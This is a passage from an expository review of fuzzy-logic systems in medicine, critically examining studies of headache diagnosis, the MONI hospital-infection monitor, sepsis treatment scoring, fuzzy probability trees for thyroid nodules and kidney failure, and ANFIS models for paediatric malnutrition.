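Yin and colleagues tested the program twice at the headache clinic of the Chinese PLA General Hospital. One test was a retrospective study of the records of 325 patients seen between November 2018 and February 2019. Three headache experts reconfirmed each diagnosis, and a neurologist who did not know their conclusions entered the symptoms. The researchers also ran an older program that applied the ICHD-3 rules without fuzzy sets.

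The prospective study included 380 patients seen in the working clinic between June 2022 and January 2023. A neurologist interviewed each patient in depth and entered the symptoms. The three experts saw the patient on the same day and made independent diagnoses, and the majority diagnosis became the reference.

| Experts' diagnosis | Crisp rules, records | Fuzzy rules, records | Fuzzy rules, clinic |
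|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine without aura | 126 of 131 | 128 of 131 | 164 of 179 (91.6%) |
| Tension-type headache | 64 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 106 of 115 (92.2%) |
| Probable migraine | 69 of 80 | 73 of 80 | 53 of 62 (85.5%) |
| Probable tension-type headache | 34 of 44 | 40 of 44 | 21 of 24 (87.5%) |
| All | 293 of 325 (90.2%) | 310 of 325 (95.4%) | 344 of 380 (90.5%) |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. For the four diagnoses, it was between 0.92 and 0.99 in the records and between 0.83 and 0.88 in the clinic. The result for probable tension-type headache in the clinic is based on 24 patients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 67% to 97%.

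These are good results for a narrow task. Every patient in both studies had one of the four diagnoses in the table, so neither study shows how the program would handle a headache caused by a tumour or an infection. Neither study tested the program with the rural general practitioners it was meant for. The program depends entirely on the headache history, and a neurologist at a specialist centre probably takes a better history than a rural general practitioner does.

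### When the experts and the program use the same criteria

The experts and the program both relied on ICHD-3, so they would agree about most patients even if the criteria were poor. The crisp program did little more than apply the written criteria, and it matched the experts in 90.2% of the records, which gives an idea of how much agreement came from using the same criteria. The fuzzy sets could improve only on the other 32 patients, and they reduced the disagreements to 15. Most of the gain came from patients given none of the four diagnoses, whose number fell from 22 with the crisp program to 11 with the fuzzy version.

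In the retrospective study, the experts and the program may also have relied on the same information, so a symptom that a doctor recorded wrongly could have misled both. In the clinic, the neurologist and the experts questioned the patient separately, and agreement fell by about five percentage points. The errors changed too. In the records, the program never confused the two families of headache, and its mistakes were all between definite, probable and no diagnosis. In the clinic, 17 of its 36 errors put a patient with migraine or probable migraine in the tension-type family, or the reverse. The separate interviews are a likely reason for this change, although the patients also differed. About half of those in the clinic study reported vomiting, compared with 17% in the records.

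The 90.5% from the clinic is therefore the better estimate of the program's performance, but it still includes the effect of the shared criteria. Yin and colleagues report no clinic results for the crisp program, so it is unclear whether the fuzzy rules had an advantage there too.

Kuncheva and Steimann asked whether a reference diagnosis is naturally crisp or has been forced to be. In the clinic study, a two-to-one vote counted the same as a unanimous one. Yin and colleagues do not report how often the experts split, so readers cannot tell whether 90.5% is lower than the agreement between two experts. A more independent test would use information that neither the experts nor the system had at the time. For example, patients could keep a headache diary for the next six months, which would show how many with probable migraine went on to meet the full criteria.

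### Counting hospital infections in Vienna

Shared criteria are less of a problem when the program is meant only to apply a definition. For example, hospitals count the infections that patients acquire in their care, and they can compare the counts only if they all use the same definitions. Agreement with trained staff who apply those definitions is therefore a sensible measure of the program's success.

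MONI, short for "monitoring of nosocomial infections", does this counting in the intensive care units of Vienna General Hospital. Klaus-Peter Adlassnig, who helped build it, had earlier developed CADIAG-2, a fuzzy program for diagnosis in internal medicine. MONI has a narrower task and runs without doctors having to answer questions. Koller, Blacky and colleagues explain in *Electronic Surveillance of Healthcare-Associated Infections with MONI-ICU* (2010) that the hospital's computers supplied it overnight with 5,000 to 6,000 measurements, laboratory results and bedside observations. At 5 am it applied its rules to every patient. Infection control staff then checked the results on screen, where they could trace each conclusion back to the raw data, and contacted the ward if necessary.

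The fuzzy part of MONI deals mainly with clinical signs. In *Electronic Surveillance of Healthcare-Associated Infections* (Koller, Blacky and colleagues, 2012), the signs of a bloodstream infection are fever, low blood pressure, a low or high white cell count, and raised C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. Any of these counts if it occurs on the day in question, the day before or the day after. Fever has a gradual boundary, and a patient can also count as feverish if staff are actively controlling their temperature.

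MONI combines these signs with a fuzzy OR, which takes the largest degree, so five signs at 0.3 give 0.3, the same as one sign alone. MYCIN's formula would give 0.83 for five certainty factors of 0.3. Taking the largest degree avoids counting overlapping evidence several times, but it does not account for the possibility that several weak signs together are stronger evidence than one.

Much of MONI remains crisp, because a laboratory either finds a bacterium in the blood or does not. *Validation of Fuzzy Sets in an Automated Detection System* (2013), by De Bruin, Blacky and colleagues, examined MONI's three definitions of infection from a central venous catheter, a tube placed in a large vein. Only one definition could produce a partial result. The study covered 24,487 patient days from ten units in 2011. At least one value was fuzzy on 86% of the days, but the infection itself was borderline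 on only 501 days, or 2.1%. A larger analysis, *Detecting borderline infection in an automated monitoring system for healthcare-associated infection* (2016), covered 49,394 patient days and found borderline results on 0.02% to 2.35% of them, depending on the type of infection.

De Bruin and colleagues tried to validate the fuzzy sets by checking whether partial values for each sign were more common on the 501 borderline days. Most were, but MONI had calculated the borderline result from those same signs, so some association was inevitable. The check did expose a weak rule for low blood pressure, which had a partial value on 65% of all days and 68% of borderline days, so it hardly helped to identify borderline days. Neither analysis followed borderline patients to see how many developed a full infection.

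### Accuracy and years of use

The main accuracy test compared a prototype with surveillance staff and clinicians who reviewed patients' charts twice a week. Both used the same European definitions. The test covered 99 admissions to two units between November 2006 and February 2007. Koller and colleagues report that the prototype found 28 of the 31 admissions with an infection or a contaminated catheter (90.3%) and raised no false alarms in the other 68, though a sample that small is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 4%. Reviewing the prototype's results took 12.5 hours, compared with 82.5 hours for the manual method.

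The prototype missed two cases because laboratory data had not reached it and one because a rule lacked a parameter. The builders expected that fixing these faults could raise sensitivity to 100%. A later evaluation, summarised by Koller, Adlassnig and colleagues in *Plea for Use of Intelligent Information and Communication Technologies in Infection Surveillance* (2014), found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 99%. *First results of a national deployment* reports a sensitivity of 86.5% and a specificity of 95.3% for an automated system that detects catheter-related bloodstream infections in six Swiss hospital networks. MONI is accurate enough to be useful, but these studies compared it with human staff, not with a crisp version of itself, so they don't show how much the fuzzy sets contributed.

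MONI shows that fuzzy systems can move beyond the pilot stage. *Monitoring of Hospital-Acquired Infections in ICUs, Vienna General Hospital*, a 2009 notice from its maker, Medexter, announced a new version for 12 units with 96 beds, replacing one that had been running since July 2007. *Healthcare-Associated Infection Surveillance and Bedside Alerts* (2014), by Adlassnig, Berger and colleagues, describes connections to ten adult and four neonatal units, with a total of 133 beds. The 2016 analysis describes the system as still in operation, so its documented use spans almost nine years.

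The counterexample has limits. It comes from the hospital where the developers worked, and Blacky, Mandl and colleagues (2011) disclose in *Fully Automated Surveillance of Healthcare-Associated Infections with MONI-ICU* that Medexter programmed the software and planned to sell it. Infection control staff routinely used the system to count cases. MONI also had an alert function to warn doctors at the bedside, which is closer to clinical decision support, but in 2014 only a few selected clinicians were testing it. European law treated the alerts as a medical device but exempted the surveillance function. A fuzzy system therefore did reach routine care, but in a role where a mistake was less likely to change a patient's treatment.

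### Sepsis treatment and the one-hour limit

A 2026 system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also looks back at care that patients have already received. Tripathi, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *How Compliant is Sepsis Treatment?*, turned eight recommendations of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign into scores from 0 to 1. A language model helped to standardise the names of drugs and laboratory samples, but fuzzy rules did the scoring. The researchers argue that treatment at 62 minutes is not categorically different from treatment at 58. For antibiotics, they therefore gave full marks up to 60 minutes and then let the score fall along half of a bell curve:

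score = exp(−(t − 60)² / (2 × 30²)), for a delay of t minutes above 60.

Treatment at 62 minutes scores 0.998, at 90 minutes 0.61 and at two hours 0.14. Clinical experts chose the shape and width of the curve, so a score of 0.61 does not mean that the patient received 61% of the benefit.

In 2,438 episodes of sepsis from a Boston hospital, the average score for antibiotic timing was only 0.24. Much of the shortfall may have causes other than slow treatment. Missing antibiotic times scored 0, and Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that their method penalises antibiotics given before the patient reached intensive care. They also applied the one-hour limit to everyone, although the campaign's 2021 guidelines allow up to three hours for some patients without shock. Even with the limit smoothed, a patient treated at three hours would score almost 0.

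The overall scores also had almost no relationship with how long patients stayed in intensive care. The correlation across 2,362 episodes was −0.026, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, although Tripathi and colleagues describe it as a consistent association. They did not study deaths. The graded scores may be fairer than a pass or fail at 60 minutes, but this study provides little evidence that they predict patients' outcomes.

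Tripathi and colleagues kept one of their eight rules as a yes-or-no test. Under this rule, staff should take blood for culture before giving antibiotics, because the drugs can kill the bacteria the laboratory needs to grow. A yes-or-no test makes sense here because the rule concerns the order of two events.

Hard limits can also help hold hospitals to a target. A hospital that gave every patient antibiotics after 75 minutes would score 0.88 on the fuzzy curve, and its managers might see no reason to change. It would score 0% against the one-hour limit, but so would a hospital that always took six hours. Publishing the actual treatment times alongside the pass rate would avoid both problems without a fuzzy curve.

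The neonatal version of MONI uses both sharp and fuzzy limits. For infection statistics, Adlassnig and colleagues count any blood sugar above 140 mg/dl as high, following a German definition shared by other hospitals. Statistics need whole numbers and definitions that are stable from year to year. For bedside alerts, the membership degree of "high" rises from 0 at 200 mg/dl to 1 at 300, because intensive care doctors wanted warnings that matched their clinical judgement. One baby with a reading of 195 mg/dl therefore counted as having high blood sugar in the statistics but did not meet the alert criterion at all.

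## A fuzzy probability tree for thyroid nodules and kidney failure

The headache, infection and sepsis systems measure how well a patient fits a written definition. But a surgeon deciding whether to remove part of a thyroid gland needs to know the chance that a nodule in it is cancerous, which has to be estimated from the records of earlier patients. Capitoli, Nobile and colleagues (2025) combine such records with fuzzy sets in *Assisting clinical diagnosis with interpretable fuzzy probabilistic modelling*. They tried their method on telling malignant thyroid nodules from benign ones and on predicting which patients with chronic kidney disease will reach kidney failure within two years.

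The method starts from an ordinary probability tree. Each level splits the patients by one variable, so a path from top to bottom describes one type of patient. The "leaf" at the end of the path shows the share of past patients of that type who had the disease. Each path is therefore an IF-THEN rule that ends in a probability. Experts choose the variables and their order and define the fuzzy sets, while the probabilities come from patient records.

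The thyroid tree uses six variables. The most informative is the class a pathologist gives to cells drawn from the nodule with a fine needle. The others are the patient's sex, age over 50, thyroiditis (an inflamed thyroid), goitre (an enlarged one) and whether the nodule is large. With five biopsy classes and two values for each other variable, there are 5 × 2⁵ = 160 possible paths. A doctor can easily follow any single path, but Capitoli and colleagues print only a schematic version because the full tree would not fit in a figure.

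### A 48-year-old with an 18 mm nodule

Capitoli and colleagues demonstrate the method on an invented patient, a 48-year-old woman with an 18 mm nodule and neither thyroiditis nor goitre. Her biopsy class is TIR3B, the Italian code for an indeterminate result with a high risk of cancer. The crisp tree classifies her as not over 50 and her nodule as not large, because it is below the 20 mm limit. Every past patient on that path had a benign nodule, so the crisp tree gives her a cancer risk of 0.

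The fuzzy tree keeps the same paths and probabilities but sends her down several paths at once. An 18 mm nodule is "large" to degree 0.8 and "not large" to degree 0.2, and her age splits in the same proportions. If age comes before size in the tree, as it does in the article's list of her features, the calculation has these four parts:

| Age group (degree) | Nodule (degree) | Weight | Share malignant in the leaf | Contribution |
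|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over 50 (0.2) | Not large (0.2) | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Not over 50 (0.2) | Large (0.8) | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Over 50 (0.8) | Not large (0.2) | 0.16 | 0.667 | 0.107 |
| Over 50 (0.8) | Large (0.8) | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.320 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.427 |

Capitoli and colleagues describe 0.427 as the probability that the nodule is benign. This must be a slip, because their equation multiplies the malignant share of each leaf by 1 and the benign share by 0, which makes 0.427 the risk of cancer and 0.573 the probability that the nodule is benign. The same wording appears in the 2023 preprint, *Assisting Clinical Practice with Fuzzy Probabilistic Decision Trees* by Ambags, Capitoli and colleagues. The method classifies a nodule as malignant if the risk is 0.5 or more, so the fuzzy tree still classifies this one as benign, as the crisp tree did. A reader who took the wording literally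 would think that the fuzzy sets had reversed the diagnosis.

The result depends heavily on the curves the experts drew. The group this woman belongs to by the crisp limits gets a weight of only 0.04, while the group she misses on both counts gets 0.64. A fuzzy set that merely blurred the limit at 50, crossing 0.5 there, would put a 48-year-old below 0.5 for "over 50". With a degree of 0.4 for both age and size, the same leaves would give

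0.4 × (0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.24.

The experts' curves both lowered and softened the limits, and Capitoli and colleagues do not report trying other curves. The age curve matters most for this patient. If the tree treated only nodule size as fuzzy, her risk would still be 0, because neither leaf for younger women contains a cancer.

Her biopsy class alone gives nearly the same estimate as the fuzzy tree. *Diagnostic Performances of the ACR-TIRADS System in Thyroid Nodules Triage* (Leni, Seminati and colleagues, 2021) lists outcomes by biopsy class for these nodules, which came from a hospital in Monza, Italy. Of the 13 nodules in her class, TIR3B, with a known outcome, five were malignant, or 38%. The crisp tree's estimate of 0 is dangerously low, since a TIR3B result normally leads to surgery. The estimate was 0 because the tree spread 13 nodules over as many as 32 paths, and the fuzzy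 sets mostly corrected the error that this splitting had caused.

### Vagueness, risk and estimation error

Capitoli and colleagues list "an estimate of uncertainties" among the strengths of their method. That phrase can mean several things, and at least three of them appear in the example.

Vagueness concerns the word "large", since someone could know the nodule's exact size and still not know whether to call it large. Risk concerns the patient, whose nodule is either malignant or not, though nobody can tell which before an operation. Estimation error concerns the figure of 0.427, which may be far from the true cancer rate among women like her because the tree was built from data on so few of them.

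Averaging over branches handles vagueness and produces an estimate of risk, but it does not reduce estimation error. The 0.667 and 0.5 in the table probably represent two nodules out of three and one out of two. The counts cannot be much larger, because the whole biopsy class contains only five cancers. If the leaves had held 200 of 300 and 100 of 200 instead, the sum would still have been 0.427, but it would have been much more reliable. The 95% confidence interval for one in two is about 1% to 99%, while for 100 in 200 it is 43% to 57%.

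This woman's case is not unusual. The thyroid tree has 401 nodules for its 160 possible paths, an average of 2.5 each, and the kidney tree has 2,599 patients for 512 paths, about five each. Even these averages overstate the useful evidence. In the thyroid data, 334 of the 401 nodules had a cystic or benign biopsy result, and none of these was malignant. The 13 TIR3B nodules, for which a doctor would most want advice, average 0.4 per TIR3B path.

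When no past patient shares a patient's full path, the method keeps the longest opening stretch that some past patient does share and predicts from everyone on it. According to the pseudocode by Ambags and colleagues, this means dropping the variables that the experts placed last. That is sensible, but the method doesn't shorten the path if even one past patient shares all of it, so a path with only one benign nodule gives a risk of exactly 0.

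The algorithm handles missing answers more crudely. If nobody knows whether a patient has thyroiditis, it gives the "yes" and "no" branches equal weight, however rare the disease is.

Showing the number of patients behind each risk would partly remedy estimation error. This would be easy to add to the program Capitoli and colleagues built, which lets a doctor look up past patients with a similar profile. If it printed "1 of 2" beside a risk of 0.5, the doctor would at least know that the estimate came from only two patients.

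### The dispute between fuzzy logic and probability

Measurement error also makes a nodule's size uncertain, apart from any vagueness in the words used to describe it. When two radiologists at Monza measured the same 17 nodules, Leni and colleagues found limits of agreement of −7.8 and 8.8 mm between their readings. If both radiologists err equally and their errors follow a bell curve, a nodule that one of them measures at 18 mm has roughly a 25% chance of actually being 20 mm or more. That probability need not match the 0.8 in the fuzzy tree, which is a membership degree.

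Some researchers have denied that anyone needs membership degrees. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, Lindley (1987) argued that probability, understood as a degree of belief, is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty, and that it can do anything the alternatives can do, and do it better. Cheeseman (1985), in *In Defense of Probability*, called the rival schemes in artificial intelligence unnecessary. In *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning* (1985), Cheeseman explained that people had turned to these schemes because they thought of probabilities as long-run frequencies, which seem to leave out much of what people are unsure about. On Cheeseman's view, fuzzy methods are not needed to cover those cases once a probability can express belief in a single proposition.

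Cheeseman regarded vagueness as uncertainty about meaning, which a probability distribution over possible meanings can represent. If 80 of 100 thyroid specialists would set the cutoff for "large" at 18 mm or lower, then the 0.8 is the probability that a specialist picked at random would call this nodule large, and it requires no new theory.

Zadeh (1985) took the opposite side in *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*, arguing that fuzzy logic could handle inferences from vague statements while conventional probability could not. The paper's example is "it is very likely that Mary is young", in which both "likely" and "young" are vague. Zadeh asked how to infer from this the likelihood that Mary is *not very* young. In *Probability Theory and Fuzzy Logic* (2002), Zadeh described the two theories as complementary rather than competitive.

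Dubois and Prade (2013) answered Cheeseman in detail in *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, a paper written in the late 1980s. They accept the definition of vagueness as uncertainty about meaning and show that it leads directly to fuzzy sets. If each person understands "young" as a range of ages, and each range lies inside the next wider one, then the share of people whose range includes a given age behaves exactly like Zadeh's membership degree.

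They reject Cheeseman's further claim that a membership degree is the conditional probability of "young" given a person's age. If "young" means a fixed range of ages, that probability is 0 or 1 for anyone whose age is known. A membership degree between 0 and 1 measures how far the statement is true, not anyone's uncertainty about it. The thyroid example supports their argument. A woman of 48 is certainly not over 50, so the 0.8 cannot be the probability that she is.

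A defender of probability can accept all this and still object to the tree. The surgeon wants to know how often a woman of 48 with an 18 mm nodule and this biopsy result has cancer, and that question contains no vague words. The tree uses "large" and "over 50" only because it cuts measurements in two. Logistic regression, which Capitoli and colleagues used for comparison, takes age in years and size in millimetres and adds up their weighted effects, so its risk changes smoothly without fuzzy sets.

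For the 48-year-old, the fuzzy tree uses evidence from somewhat older women. That is reasonable if risk rises gradually with age, but then the weight given to this evidence should be estimated from the records, not from the meaning of a word. The tree is also inconsistent, because a past patient of 48 counted entirely as "not over 50" when it was built, while a new patient of 48 counts mainly as "over 50". This objection is hard to answer for a tree that predicts outcomes, but weaker against a system such as MONI, which only has to apply a definition.

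Dubois and Prade's second complaint about probability is that a single number doesn't distinguish ignorance from evidence of even odds. Someone who knows nothing about a coin and someone who has tossed it a million times, with equal numbers of heads and tails, will both give heads a probability of 0.5. To tell the two apart, Dubois and Prade use a pair of numbers, one for how far the evidence supports a statement and one for how far it leaves the statement possible. For heads, the pair is 0 and 1 before any tosses, and 0.5 and 0.5 after the million tosses.

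Cheeseman relied on the physicist Richard Cox's theorem that any numerical measure of credibility meeting a few conditions must behave like a probability. One condition is that the credibility of a statement determines the credibility of its opposite. Dubois and Prade reply that this condition rules out pairs of numbers, so the theorem cannot show that such pairs are unnecessary. Bayesian statisticians answer differently, by putting a probability distribution on the coin's bias that is wide before the tosses and narrow afterwards.

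Either approach would help with a leaf that contains two nodules, one of them cancerous. The fuzzy tree uses neither, so its single number, like the 0.5 for the coin, doesn't show the difference.

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "uncertainty" for different things. Wise and Henrion (2013), in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, another paper from the 1980s, observe that the theories are hard to compare because they start from different ideas of what uncertainty is. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) distinguishes truth, which probability deals with, from meaning, which fuzzy logic deals with. Whatever the fuzzy tree's weights mean, its output is supposed to be a risk, so researchers can check its calibration as they would for any other risk.

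### Results for thyroid nodules

Capitoli and colleagues divided the 401 nodules into a training set and a test set, and computed 95% confidence intervals from 1,000 resampled data sets. They tested the two probability trees, logistic regression, and a standard decision tree, in which an algorithm chooses the splits. Every model classified a nodule as malignant if its predicted risk was 0.5 or more.

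| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy probability tree | 83.2% (55.6–100) | 98.3% (95.7–100) | 96.9% (94.1–99) |
| Crisp probability tree | 82.2% (55.6–100) | 98.2% (94.6–100) | 96.8% (93.1–99) |
| Logistic regression | 82.7% (55.6–100) | 98.5% (95.7–100) | 97.1% (94.1–100) |
| Decision tree | 79.8% (55.6–100) | 98.0% (94.6–100) | 96.3% (93.1–99) |

The intervals do not support any ranking of the models, although Capitoli and colleagues suggest that the fuzzy tree may be the most useful because it has the highest sensitivity. Only 34 of the 401 nodules were malignant, and the reported limits fit test sets of about 101 nodules with nine cancers, since five out of nine is 55.6%. In a test set of that size, detecting one more or one fewer cancer changes sensitivity by 11 percentage points. The fuzzy tree's sensitivity is half a point higher than that of logistic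 regression, which amounts to one extra cancer found in every 22 such test sets.

A rule with a single condition, flagging every nodule with a biopsy class of TIR3B or higher, does about as well as any of the four models. By Leni and colleagues' counts, it finds 32 of the 34 cancers (94.1%) and raises nine false alarms among 367 benign nodules, for an accuracy of 97.3%. At its reported rates, the fuzzy tree would find about 28 of the cancers and raise about six false alarms.

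The cut-off probably explains much of this difference. The average TIR3B nodule has a 38% risk of cancer, which is below the cut-off of 0.5, so a model that estimates the risk correctly will call most of these nodules benign. Whether that is right depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to operate unnecessarily. A cut-off of 0.5 is appropriate only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

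The experts' choice of variables may also have limited the fuzzy tree's performance. Seminati, Capitoli and colleagues (2021), in *Use of Diagnostic Criteria from ACR and EU-TIRADS Systems*, had already fitted an ordinary decision tree to the same nodules. It selected two ultrasound features that the fuzzy tree doesn't use, bright spots inside the nodule and an irregular edge, as helpful for indeterminate biopsies. With these and the biopsy class, it detected 31 of the 34 cancers with nine false alarms, although the researchers tested it on the same nodules they had used to build it.

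We can learn little from these figures about the patients who most need help. The hospital lost track of 78 of the 117 nodules with an indeterminate biopsy, which left 39 in the study. Surgeons removed only 49 nodules in all, so for most of the others "benign" means that an ultrasound scan a year later showed nothing suspicious. Leni and colleagues acknowledge that a year is too short to be sure, because some thyroid cancers grow very slowly.

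### Results for kidney failure

The kidney study is a better test because it has 2,599 patients from 46 hospitals and clinics and many more cases of the outcome. Its tree has six fuzzy variables: age and the levels of creatinine, haemoglobin, potassium, phosphate and urinary protein. That makes its arithmetic much harder to follow. The thyroid patient's risk was a sum over four leaves, but the risk for a kidney patient who is borderline on all six variables is a sum over 2⁶ = 64. Capitoli and colleagues argue that doctors can follow a tree more easily than the log-odds of logistic regression, and concede only that the fuzzy version takes slightly more mental effort. For a borderline patient, a regression with one coefficient per variable may well be easier to check than the fuzzy tree.

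They used 250 resampled data sets here and again a cut-off of 0.5:

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy probability tree | 62.2% (52.9–72.3) | 82.5% (77.3–87.3) | 77.2% (73.8–80.2) |
| Crisp probability tree | 56.7% (47.6–66.4) | 84.1% (78.4–89.2) | 76.9% (73.7–80) |
| Logistic regression | 52.2% (45.3–59.4) | 93.5% (91.5–95.6) | 82.7% (80.6–84.8) |
| Decision tree | 53.1% (44.7–61.1) | 82.2% (78.3–85.6) | 74.6% (71.7–77.2) |

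These figures imply that about 26% of the patients progressed to kidney failure, so a program that predicted it for nobody would be right 74% of the time. The fuzzy tree is three percentage points more accurate than that. It has the highest sensitivity of the models, but its interval overlaps all the others. Logistic regression has higher specificity and accuracy than the fuzzy tree, and the two models' intervals do not overlap on either measure.

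In a group of 1,000 such patients, 260 of whom will progress, the fuzzy tree would correctly flag 162 and raise about 130 false alarms. Logistic regression would correctly flag 136 and raise 48. The fuzzy tree therefore finds 26 more patients but raises about 81 more false alarms. That could be worthwhile if early warning is valuable, but it does not make the fuzzy tree better at distinguishing patients who will progress from those who won't, since logistic regression would also flag more people with a lower cut-off.

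A rough calculation suggests that logistic regression would then match the fuzzy tree. It would have to flag 107 more patients, of whom 26 (24%) would have to progress. Of all the patients it left unflagged, 15% progress, and the next 107 would be those with the highest remaining scores, starting just below 0.5. A model that ranks patients even moderately well should reach 24% in that group.

The AUC would have settled the matter by comparing the models over all cut-offs, but Capitoli and colleagues do not report one for either disease. They also report no check of calibration, and the 2023 preprint contains neither. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* treats classification at a cut-off as a separate domain from discrimination and calibration, so good results in one do not establish good results in the others. The omission is particularly important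 for this method because its main selling point is that it gives the doctor a probability instead of a classification, and the study tested only the classifications.

Capitoli and colleagues also want doctors to use the tree for "what if" questions, such as whether a patient would have kept their kidney function on a certain blood pressure drug. Ambags and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had yet to develop this function. The later article describes a program in which a doctor can change a patient's details and see how the risk changes. But the new risk is only the rate among past patients who matched the changed details. Doctors are cautious with this drug because it can raise potassium to dangerous levels, so the patients who took it probably differed from those who did not. Capitoli and colleagues say that causal links between the levels of their trees are hard to prove.

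Capitoli and colleagues conclude that the method may not yet perform well enough for daily clinical use, and they plan to test it on a larger group of patients from elsewhere. For kidney disease it would also have to compete with the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which international guidelines already recommend but which they did not run on their patients. The equation needs only age, sex, a measure of kidney filtration and the amount of protein in the urine. In 2026, *Similar predictive performance and clinical utility of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation* reported AUCs of 0.95 to 0.97 among 27,125 people in Stockholm. *Planning of kidney replacement therapy in advanced CKD using the KFRE formula*, from the same year, found a two-year AUC of 0.82 (0.73 to 0.91) among 503 Spanish patients, who were harder to rank because they all had advanced disease. Both studies also checked calibration,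 and in Spain the equation slightly underestimated the risk.

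## Neuro-fuzzy networks trained on small groups of patients

In the thyroid tree, experts drew the curves for "large" and "over 50", and slightly different curves would have nearly halved one patient's estimated risk. A neuro-fuzzy system instead adjusts its curves to fit patient records. Jang (1993) designed the best-known such system, *ANFIS*, to learn from both human rules and examples of inputs with their correct outputs. In the four medical studies below, doctors wrote none of the rules, so the rules are only as good as the data, which in two of the studies came from fewer than 200 children.

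### The five layers of ANFIS

ANFIS arranges a Sugeno system, whose rules end in formulas, as a network with five layers. For a patient with measurements x₁ to xₙ and a system with R rules, the layers work as follows:

1. Layer 1 converts each measurement into a membership degree. Designers often use a Gaussian function, a bell-shaped curve with centre c and width σ: μ(x) = exp(−(x − c)² / (2σ²)).
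2. Layer 2 multiplies the degrees in each rule's antecedent to get its firing strength, wᵢ.
3. Layer 3 divides each firing strength by the total, so that the results add up to 1: w̄ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + w_R).
4. Layer 4 works out each rule's formula, fᵢ = pᵢ₁x₁ + … + pᵢₙxₙ + rᵢ, and multiplies it by w̄ᵢ.
5. Layer 5 adds up the results: y = w̄₁f₁ + … + w̄_R f_R.

The two fever rules fit this scheme, with constants in place of the formulas. For the patient with a temperature of 37.9 °C and a pulse of 104, multiplication gives firing strengths of 0.27 and 0.55, which layer 3 normalizes to 0.33 and 0.67.

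Training has to set the centres and widths in layer 1 and the coefficients in layer 4. Jang's hybrid method alternates between the two. In the forward pass, the program keeps the curves fixed, so each patient's normalised strengths are known and the output is a weighted sum of the unknown coefficients. For the fever patient it is 0.33a + 0.67b, where a and b are the risks in the two consequents. This sum should be close to 1 if the patient turned out to have an infection and close to 0 if not. Every patient supplies one such equation, and the method of least squares finds the a and b that give the smallest total squared error in a single calculation.

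In the backward pass, the program keeps the coefficients fixed and works out how the error would change if each curve moved or widened slightly. It then takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new c = old c − η × (slope of the error with respect to c),

where η sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. The program repeats the two passes until the error is small enough or it reaches a set number of rounds.

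Jang and Sun, in *Neuro-Fuzzy Modeling and Control*, call an expert's choice of curve quite subjective. Training replaces that choice with the curve that best fits the data, which is an advantage if the data are plentiful. With few patients, however, the curve may mostly reflect chance.

The number of rules makes this worse. A system with five inputs, each described by three words, needs 243 rules to cover every combination. Each rule ends in a formula with six coefficients, for a total of 1,458 coefficients, and the 15 membership functions need another 30 numbers. A study with 142 patients would have to estimate more than ten numbers per patient. MathWorks' *Neuro-Adaptive Learning and ANFIS*, the guide to a widely used program for building these systems, warns that ANFIS tends to overfit, meaning that it learns peculiarities of the training data that do not recur in new cases. For systems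 with four or five inputs or more, it suggests subtractive clustering, which finds dense groups of similar cases and creates one rule for each.

### Thirty inputs and one rule

Hospitals want to identify malnourished children soon after admission, but existing screening questionnaires vary widely in accuracy. In *Development and Validation of Non-Invasive Machine-Learning Screening Models for Pediatric Malnutrition*, Klanjšek, Povalej Bržan and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on them with data from 180 children on six wards of a Slovenian hospital. A nurse went through a 94-item questionnaire with the parents and, where possible, the child. Doctors who had not seen the answers judged whether each child was at risk.

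The questionnaire produced 277 variables. The researchers kept the 30 that best predicted the doctors' judgement and used them to train several kinds of model on the first 142 children. For ANFIS, they used subtractive clustering in MATLAB with the default settings. This produced a single cluster, so the finished system had a single rule.

That rule has 60 numbers for its 30 Gaussian functions (a centre and a width for each) and 31 for its linear formula (30 coefficients and a constant). Sixty of these 91 numbers have no effect on the output, so the total is less of a concern for a group of 142 children than it seems.

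The reason lies in layer 3. With only one rule, the program divides the rule's firing strength by itself. A child who fits the rule to degree 0.9 gets 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and a child who fits it to degree 0.001 gets 0.001 / 0.001 = 1. The output for every child is therefore just the formula:

y = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₃₀x₃₀ + r.

This would not hold for every Sugeno system, because some sum the rules' outputs without dividing by the total strength. But Klanjšek and colleagues used the ANFIS editor from MathWorks, which states that its ANFIS training requires the weighted average. Their model is therefore an ordinary linear regression, and the fuzzy sets have no effect on its output.

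Two details in the article fit this conclusion. First, training stopped after two rounds, although the researchers had allowed 30. Least squares finds the best coefficients in one step, and gradient descent then can't improve the fit because moving a membership curve does not change the output. Second, the outputs for children in the training set ranged from −0.24 to 1.30, although the target was always 0 or 1. A linear regression can also produce outputs below 0 or above 1.

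The ANFIS model in the study by Klanjšek and colleagues cannot capture non-linear interactions between clinical signs, although the researchers suggest that it did well because it can. The model could be written as a list of 30 weights for a nurse to add up. The researchers list it among the complex models, but of the other models in the study, it is most similar to the lasso, a form of linear regression that drops weak predictors, which they list among the simple, interpretable ones.

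### Results in 38 children

The researchers tested the models on 38 more children, admitted to the same wards a few months later. The doctors judged 15 of them to be at risk.

| Model | Inputs | At-risk children found (of 15) | Other children cleared (of 23) | Reported AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic programming | 20 | 15 | 23 | 1.000 |
| Neural network (MATLAB) | 30 | 15 | 22 | 0.978 |
| ANFIS | 30 | 14 | 21 | 0.923 |
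| Decision tree with one question | 1 | at least 12 | 19 | at least 0.813 |

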